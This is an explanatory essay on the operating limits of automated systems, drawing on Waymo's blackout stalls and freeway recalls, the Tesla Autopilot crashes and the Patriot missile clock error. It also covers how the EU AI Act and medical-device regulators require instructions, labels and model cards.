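Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a car has to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins stopping on its own, except in an emergency. At 130 km/h, it covers 360 metres in that time. A car that first detects an obstacle at 150 metres has about four seconds, so it can't leave that obstacle to the driver. Handing over is a reasonable fallback for limits the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped road, but the car also needs a fallback it can carry out alone for conditions it can't predict.

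Robotaxis have no driver to hand over to. They can stop, or ask someone in a remote office for help and wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So they could recognise the condition and usually handled it correctly.

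In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) described the day to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote workers rose far above the usual level, and the workers fell behind. Some cars waited for answers at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

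Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of them. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

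Even so, SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars run into difficulty at different times, but a blackout causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

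A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 30 operators, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, the operators receive about 26 requests a minute. They can answer 30, so few cars wait long. Now suppose dark traffic signals make each car ask for help after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 30 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 300 cars moving. Another 30 cars are being helped at any moment, and the other 470 are stopped in the street. Each car asks for help only three times as often while driving, but the wait has grown from almost nothing to about 16 minutes. This would explain why the earlier, smaller outages gave no warning.

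The situation was probably worse than this calculation suggests, because stopped cars cause new problems for the cars behind them. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He also suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests work poorly once requests exceed capacity. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about what went wrong that day, although the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of the design.

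Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, and the cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Waymo's Chinmay Jain in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). These changes should help in the next blackout, but they would do less in an earthquake or a flood, which could leave hundreds of cars in situations that no one has prepared an instruction for. SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to tell the city when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

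### The fallback has an envelope too

The event that triggers a fallback can also disable what the fallback needs. Waiting for a remote answer was a sound fallback for one car at one dark signal, but it depended on how many other cars were requesting answers, which is not a property of the car or the junction. It also depended on a working phone network, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well.

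Stopping isn't always an adequate fallback either. When a vehicle can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the main standard for driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that stops in a traffic lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, because it still needs a person to get it out of trouble.

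The delivery company could write an envelope for each of the robot's fallbacks, as it did for normal operation:

| Fallback | Works if | May fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where it is | The pavement is wide enough for people to pass | It is on a crossing, or in front of a fire station |
| Drive at walking pace | The problem is poor visibility | The problem is ice on a slope |
| Ask remote staff | Few robots ask at once and the phone network works | A storm hits the whole district |
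| Return to the shop | The route back is inside the envelope | Snow has fallen behind it |

These limits need evidence too, and the company will have less of it because fallbacks are rare. If the robot has asked for help 100 times and staff always answered promptly, the 3/n bound still allows a failure rate of up to 3%. The bound also assumes that the next request will come in circumstances like those of the first 100. If those came one at a time on quiet days, they provide almost no evidence of how staff would handle fifty requests in the same minute. The company can easily test that case before a storm causes it, by having all its robots ask for help at once.

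## Restricting use by design and revising the limits after incidents

A delivery robot that never goes out in snow doesn't need a fallback for snow. The company could print a warning on the box, which customers can ignore, or it could enforce the limit by fitting a lock that keeps the robot from starting in snow or by not taking orders while snow is falling.

### Why warnings come last

The main standards for machinery (ISO 12100) and medical devices (ISO 14971) rank measures in the same order as the ISO/IEC guide, with information for users last. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the same order for high-risk AI systems. The provider must eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and then inform the organisations that deploy the system and train them where appropriate.

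According to ISO 12100, measures built into a machine are likely to keep working, while guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. Suppose the robot makes 1,200 snowy trips in January and fails on one in ten. The company is considering a warning that 60% of customers would follow, a sensor and stopping system that works on 84% of snowy trips, and new treads that would cut the failure rate to one in 100. The 84% comes from the earlier example, and the other effects are invented.

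| Measure | Snowy trips completed or attempted | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 120 |
| Warning | 480 | 48 |
| Sensor and stop | 192 | 19 |
| New treads | 1,200 | 12 |

The treads prevent the most failures, don't depend on anyone noticing the snow, and still let customers get their dinners. With all three measures, the company could expect less than one failure, as long as the customers who ignore warnings don't also live on the steepest streets.

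The ranking would change if the treads were poor, so the order is a rule about what to try first, not a guarantee of which measure will work best. It is useful partly because a company has a financial reason to start with a warning, which costs almost nothing to print. The company won't know whether 60% or 10% of customers follow the warning until those customers have the robot. Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to count information for users as reducing risk at all. That seems too strict for a warning that prevents 72 failures, but it does stop a manufacturer from assuming that number in advance.

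AI developers have an equivalent of each step. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from a language model's training data, so the model learned little about the subject. This is a change to the design, and it withstood a good deal of later retraining meant to put the knowledge back. But the model could still use such information if a user supplied it in the prompt. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a protective device, and a usage policy is information for users.

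### Limits that users can't ignore

General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers a car on the motorway, works only on roads that the company has mapped, so the driver can't switch it on in a side street. This location lock needs only a satellite receiver and a map.

Speed caps are a simple way to restrict use by design. In the European Union, the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle stops assisting at 25 km/h. Some owners buy kits that remove the cap, so even a limit that most users can't ignore may need protection against tampering.

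A developer can also block individual functions, as the delivery company did when it gave its customer-service agent read-only access to orders and capped refunds at £20. Access tiers give different functions to different people, as when Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation. Tiers depend on checking reliably who belongs in each one, and an invited user can still make a mistake or lose a password.

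Usage policies are the weakest of these limits because they cannot block a use unless something enforces them. In October 2025 OpenAI's policies prohibited tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT continued to answer health questions, and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said its behaviour had not changed. Developers can enforce a policy with filters or by closing the accounts of people who break it, although closing an account comes after the harm. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no account to close.

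### Tesla's Autopilot and the limit in the manual

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and at a set speed but required constant supervision. Tesla had told owners in the manual to stay fully attentive and to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not enforce these instructions.

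The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2017. It found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect traffic crossing the car's path. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver.

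In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, at Delray Beach, killing the Tesla's driver. By February 2020 the other five manufacturers had replied to the NTSB's recommendations, and the Board's chairman complained that Tesla had not formally done so. Tesla told the investigators that such design limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

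This argument has some force, because a driver who supervises properly can see the lorry and brake, so the car can be used safely in some conditions that the system can't handle alone. But supervision had failed in both crashes. Tesla could also have restricted where the system worked. Since 2016 its software had capped Autosteer's speed on residential roads and roads without a central divider, so the car already had some way to distinguish types of road.

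The case that reached a jury began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

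On 1 August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict and refused to order a new trial.

The jury's verdict shows that a limit in the manual may not protect a company that knows drivers are ignoring it. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had separately reached a similar view. In 2024 it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls, but owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.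 One verdict doesn't oblige every manufacturer to install location locks, and because the jurors also heard about Tesla's advertising, nobody can say how much the missing lock influenced them.

### Waymo's limits in 2026

Waymo owns and runs its robotaxis, so it can change the conditions in which they drive without having to persuade other owners. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, the company narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation" that same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

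This restriction was the interim remedy in the recall that followed in May, and Waymo had not yet finished the permanent one. The car had sensed the danger but responded badly, so better sensors would not have been enough, and changing the driving software takes longer than changing a map. The first restriction may have been too narrow, since Waymo suspended its Atlanta service over floods a month later, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

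In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

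Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo did not describe in the filing what tests had justified the return.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to a filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones.

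On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, though it announced the ban only on the 17th. It had found that Waymo's freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed lanes, but there was no permanent remedy yet.

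| Recall | Incidents behind it | Vehicles | Restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding, May | One on 20 April | 3,791 | Weather controls and map changes from 20 April | In development at filing |
| Construction zones, June | Six in April, seven on 18 May | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions from 19 May | 16 to 29 June |
| Closed lanes, November | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, three on 9 November | 4,488 | No freeways anywhere in the country | In development |

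The vehicle counts differ because the recalls cover different fleets. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations and appears to include every self-driving car Waymo had. The figure of 3,871 is from the June recall, though it is sometimes cited for November.

Some dates also differ between sources. NHTSA's letter to Waymo (2026) dates the company's report on flooding 1 May, while the published form has 6 May. For the June recall, NHTSA's letter (2026) has 12 June, while the published form, an amended version, has 2 July. Waymo's return to freeways on 25 June also seems to conflict with press coverage. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return in late July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following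 Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days of 30 July. Most likely, Waymo returned in stages and the public noticed the later ones.

Waymo's earlier restrictions depended on knowing about a closure or recognising one, which its cars did badly. A ban on all freeways can be applied from the map alone. It also excludes many miles that the cars could have driven without trouble, but nobody had found a narrower rule that worked.

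In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, asked the company to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix. Waymo's recall in December relied on new software rather than on restricting its hours. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that remedy had failed, because most of the violations had come after it. Keeping the cars off the road while pupils were travelling would have been crude, but it would have prevented violations during those hours even if the software failed.

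### When to lift a restriction

Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the software update on 6 November had changed nothing, Waymo would have had about a 5% chance of going the next two weeks without an incident. It would therefore have needed at least two incident-free weeks to say with 95% confidence that the update had helped at all. To show that incidents had become ten times rarer, it would have needed about 20 incident-free weeks with the same amount of freeway driving.

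Even this is optimistic, because the incidents came in clusters. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and three more entered closed lanes on the 9th. If one badly marked closure can cause several incidents, the eight incidents may amount to only four or five separate tests of the software, and Waymo needs a longer period without incidents to be sure of an improvement.

While Waymo's driverless cars are banned from California freeways, they can't build a record of driving there without incident. Waymo can recreate freeway closures on a test track or in simulation, where it can also choose the difficult ones. The ban applies to its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). California has a separate permit for testing with a human driver, so Waymo can presumably send cars to real closures with someone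 ready to brake. It would then have to count every time the driver intervened and work out what the car would have done without the intervention.

### Why the crash rates stayed low

The eleven incidents in October and November do not change Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because none of them was a crash. When a car drives through a construction zone without crashing, it adds a few miles to Waymo's total but no injuries.

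But eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If each carried a 24% risk of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The regulator was concerned about what could happen if construction workers were standing in the lane the next time.

At the October rate, Waymo would have about 80 such incidents a year. If one in 100 killed somebody, which is a guess, that would be about 0.8 deaths a year. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, and average American drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate. A fault that has so far added nothing to the crash statistics could then cause more than a third as many deaths as average drivers would over the same distance. If the risk were one in 10,000, the fault would hardly matter. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer, and Waymo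 can't responsibly collect it by letting its cars continue.

California can be right to keep Waymo's cars off freeways even if they are much safer than human drivers on the streets where they do most of their driving. Their low crash rate would be a good argument against banning them everywhere, but the state has not proposed that, and Waymo still operates on California's surface streets.

### Responsibility for use outside the envelope

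Waymo decides where its cars go, but most manufacturers sell to people who decide for themselves how to use the product, and some will use it in conditions that nobody has tested.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of such misuse is close to the one in the ISO/IEC guide, but adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. Its preamble states that manufacturers should expect misuse due to a lack of concentration. It also rules out the defence that a warning made an otherwise defective product safe.

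Misuse becomes easier to foresee once it has happened. The Williston crash in 2016 may have surprised Tesla, but the company could not have been surprised when a driver used Autopilot on the wrong kind of road in 2019. Similarly, once the delivery company has records of customers sending the robot out in snow, it can no longer treat each case as one customer's mistake.

In American medicine, by contrast, a doctor may use a legally marketed drug or device for a purpose the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally may not promote that use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. Doctors sometimes have good reasons for off-label use, because manufacturers often run no trials on children or people with rare diseases,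 and those patients still need treatment.

Off-label use is harder to judge with an AI system than with a drug. A doctor who prescribes an adult drug to a child can reason about the dose and watch for side effects. Suppose the same doctor takes a program built to find fractures in adults' X-rays and uses it on a seven-year-old. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like fractures to someone who has seen only adults. The doctor has no comparable way to predict how the program will interpret a growth plate, and its output looks as confident as usual.

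The company behind IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, has tied its own responsibility to the product's label. The FDA authorised the system in 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, argued with Tobey and Char (2020) that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for wrong results when doctors use the systems properly and on-label. Outside those conditions, the doctor carries more of the responsibility. This gives the maker a reason to test thoroughly under the labelled conditions and the doctor a reason to learn what those conditions are. It works less well if the label is vague or the doctor hasn't read it.

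A deployer can also change what a system is for. Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose chatbot for writing emails and uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the firm takes on the legal duties of a provider under Article 25, including risk management and testing. The original developer has to supply the information the firm needs, unless the developer had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

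That exception is reasonable for a developer that actually prevents such uses. But any developer can add the sentence to its terms without making its chatbot any less ready to rank applicants. The legal duty then moves to a firm that may not know it has one, and the applicants are no better protected. It would be fairer to ask what the developer did to enforce its restriction, as the jury in effect asked of Tesla.

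### How tight the limits should be

The case for tight limits is strongest when the people at risk did not choose the risk. A construction worker on US Route 101 gets nothing from a passenger's faster trip to the airport. A company can also loosen the limits later, as evidence comes in, but it can't undo a death. And users can't make an informed choice about an untested condition, because nobody knows how often the system fails in it.

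Tight limits also have drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in incident reports. A passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may take a car with a tired human driver instead. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the choice between introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver and waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, waiting led to many additional deaths, partly because they assumed the cars would improve faster once in use. This supports early release in general, but it doesn't justify continuing to use the cars in conditions where they keep making the same dangerous mistake.

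Makers may also set limits to protect themselves. A company that is liable only when its program is used within the limits has a reason to make them narrow, and to exclude children because testing on them is expensive. If a specialist is available to read a seven-year-old's X-ray, the hospital should not use a program that hasn't been tested on children. If nobody qualified will see the X-ray until Monday, a second opinion from the program might be better than none, provided the doctor knows that it hasn't been tested on children.

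In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, removed the locks that had kept its drones from taking off near American airports and other sensitive sites, and replaced them with warnings. DJI said that responsibility belonged with the operator, and that waiting for permission to unlock a drone had delayed emergency services. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, objected that there was substantial evidence that the locks had made aviation safer, and worried about pilots who knew little of the rules.

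DJI was right that a lock can do harm when a rescue team has to wait for it, but it could have given rescue teams an immediate override and kept the lock for everyone else. Hospitals do something similar with patient records. In an emergency, a doctor can open a restricted file at once, and the system logs the access for later review. An override like this suits cases where a trained user has a good reason and the risk falls mainly on someone who would otherwise go without help. It also leaves a record of what happened outside the envelope that the maker can use when it next revises the limits. It would not suit the delivery robot's customers in a snowstorm, because people on the pavement would bear most of the risk.

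## What users must be told, and how to write it

If a company can't keep people from using its product in untested conditions, or can't do so in time, it has to tell them about the limit. Telling users is the last resort for reducing risk, but for several days in February 1991 a warning was all the US Army could offer its Patriot missile crews.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. They expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army kept it in fixed positions and used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about Mach 5. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, explains how the computer's clock then caused a failure.

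When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second from its last restart. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to 0.34 seconds, and a missile travelling at 2,000 metres a second covers almost 700 metres in that time.

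| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

GAO gives the percentages for 8 and 20 hours, and the others follow in proportion.

On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so a battery would start to miss Scuds after about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed other crews were not running their systems for 8 hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

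On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and that better software was coming. It did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail.

On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The new software arrived the next day. Restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

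### The parts of a usable notice

A crew whose system had been running for two days could reasonably have concluded that the message did not apply to them. They needed seven pieces of information to act on it. The middle column follows GAO's description of the message, and the last column gives a rewritten version.

| Part | Message of 21 February | Rewritten notice |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Long run times | Running the computer without a restart while defending against Scuds |
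| Threshold | "Very long" | Restart after 4 hours. Tracking is clearly worse after 8, and after about 20 you will miss Scuds |
| How to recognise it | Nothing | Write down the time of every restart and count from there |
| What goes wrong | The range gate shifts and the target is offset | The radar looks in the wrong place and the battery does not fire |
| What to do | New software is coming | Turn the computer off and on every 4 hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. Neighbouring batteries should take turns |
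| Remaining risk | Nothing | You cannot fire during a restart. We calculated the 20 hours from data at 8 hours and have not tested it |
| Version and date | New software is coming | 21 February 1991. Applies until you install the software released on 16 February |

The Army could have written this on 21 February with the information it already had. The four-hour interval is a choice, consistent with GAO's remark that restarting every few hours would have prevented any significant shift. After four hours, the range gate has shifted by about 10%.

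The notice has to state how long the remedy takes the system out of action, because crews must weigh that against other risks. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear of causing a shutdown, so they might well have hesitated to order regular restarts. But a 90-second restart every four hours disables a battery only 0.6% of the time. Installing a software update took at least an hour, as long as 40 restarts, and the Army updated the Patriot's software six times during the conflict.

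The condition mentions Scuds because the shift also depends on the target's speed. For an aircraft at Mach 2, the shift would be two fifths as large as for a Scud. If the gate were the same size, a crew facing only aircraft could have run the system for about 50 hours before losing track of them.

Different people need different parts of a notice. A deployer is the organisation that decides to use a system, an operator is the person at the controls, and an affected person is anyone else the system can harm. At Dhahran, a limit on run times would have been useful to Army commanders, who could have arranged for batteries to take turns, and to the crew, who could have restarted the system, but not to the soldiers in the barracks. For the delivery robot, the deployer is a restaurant, the operators are the staff who load it, and the affected people include everyone on the pavement. A pedestrian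 doesn't need to know the rain limit but might want to know that the robot may not stop, and whom to call if it blocks the way.

### Instructions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a list of what providers of high-risk systems must put in their instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the text as it stood in July 2026, the instructions go to deployers and have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover:

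- the system's intended purpose, and who provides it
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that tests have established, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and requirements for input data
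- measures for human oversight
- the system's expected lifetime, and any maintenance it needs, including how often

A rule to restart every four hours would belong under maintenance. The list covers most of the seven parts in some form, but it doesn't mention the version or date of the instructions and doesn't require a list of untested conditions. A provider does have to name foreseeable circumstances that may reduce accuracy, such as snow for a robot sold in Chicago. But a provider that has never tested in snow can't say how much worse the robot gets, and may just write that snow "may affect performance", which would help users as little as "very long run times".

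None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed it in 2026. Under the amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act's rules on reducing risk through design, and on firms that turn a chatbot into a recruitment tool, start on the same dates.

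Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that starts selling a recruitment program to private companies in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to write these instructions. The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so machinery law would probably govern the delivery robot's instructions.

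Deployers will in turn have to follow a system's instructions for use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. This makes exact wording more important, because a restaurant can't know whether it has complied with a limit such as "not in adverse weather".

### Labels for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have given more thought to who reads the information and when. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) sets out voluntary principles that the British regulator wrote with FDA and Health Canada. The intended audiences are the people who use a device, the patients who receive care with it, and those who decide whether to buy or pay for it. The regulators advise makers to disclose known gaps in their data, such as poorly represented groups of patients, and known situations in which the inputs won't match the data used in testing.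 They also suggest showing a warning on screen at a risky step, or when a particular kind of input appears, instead of leaving it in a manual.

American law requires labelling that lets a layperson or a licensed practitioner use a medical device safely for its intended purpose. In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on what this labelling should include for devices that use AI. It recommends describing the test data, the performance in important subgroups and all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know this when the program suggests that form. Patients who operate the device, interpret its results or make decisions based on them count as users and should get material at a suitable reading level.

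The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has no draft guidance for devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots, but it issued a discussion paper in August and asked for comments (FDA, 2026).

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists what labelling may need to include. One item is "when and for how long the device should be used", information the Patriot crews lacked. Others are the testing conditions, known limitations, and any qualifications the user needs. If a device contains a general-purpose model from another company, users should also learn about that model's limits. The draft is meant for manufacturers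 and has no legal force.

FDA's draft includes a completed model card for an invented program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". A model card summarizes a model's purpose, tests and limits. This one is much better than the Patriot message. It gives a version number, a minimum age of 22, a recording length of ten seconds and four compatible recording devices. The program flags 84% of patients who have the disease and clears 83% of those who don't. FDA also explains in plain language that among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the program will correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136.

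But the card has two gaps that could mislead a busy doctor. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, and the card mentions this only in the study's exclusion criteria. The section on whom to use the program for doesn't rule these patients out, so a doctor has to infer from the study's design that nobody knows how the program performs on them. The program rejects recordings that fail its quality checks, but FDA doesn't say whether those checks would detect a pacemaker.

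The other gap concerns the operational profile. According to the card, 55% of flagged patients have the disease. This is true if one patient in five has it, as in the study, but the card doesn't attach that condition to the figure. Suppose a clinic uses the program for routine check-ups, where only one patient in 50 has the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it will correctly flag 17 and wrongly flag 167, so only about 9% of flagged patients will have the disease. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but a doctor at the clinic who relies on the 55% figure will frighten many healthy people.

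### Model cards, system cards and documents for developers

Developers of general-purpose AI models also publish model cards. Some publish system cards, which are usually longer and are supposed to also cover the safeguards and other software around the model. In the EU, a developer must give information to downstream providers, the firms that build products on its model. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

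The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that downstream providers need to understand a model and its capabilities well. But the minimum list in the Commission's *Annex XII* is mostly about how to connect the model to other software. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, input formats and licence, and information about training and test data. It doesn't include test results, known failures or the conditions that cause them. A firm that builds a recruitment tool will have to tell its customers how accurate the tool is and what may reduce that accuracy, so it will need either more information than the list requires or tests of its own.

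| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 instructions | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Voluntary | Operators, patients, and people who buy or pay for devices |
| FDA's draft on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Operators, including patients who use a device themselves |
| IMDRF's list | Draft, not binding | Operators |
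| Annex XII information | Binding since August 2025 | Downstream providers |
| Model and system cards | Mostly voluntary | Anyone |

These documents offer very little to people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Only the three regulators' principles name patients who receive care with a device as a separate audience.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, the measures used to evaluate it and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

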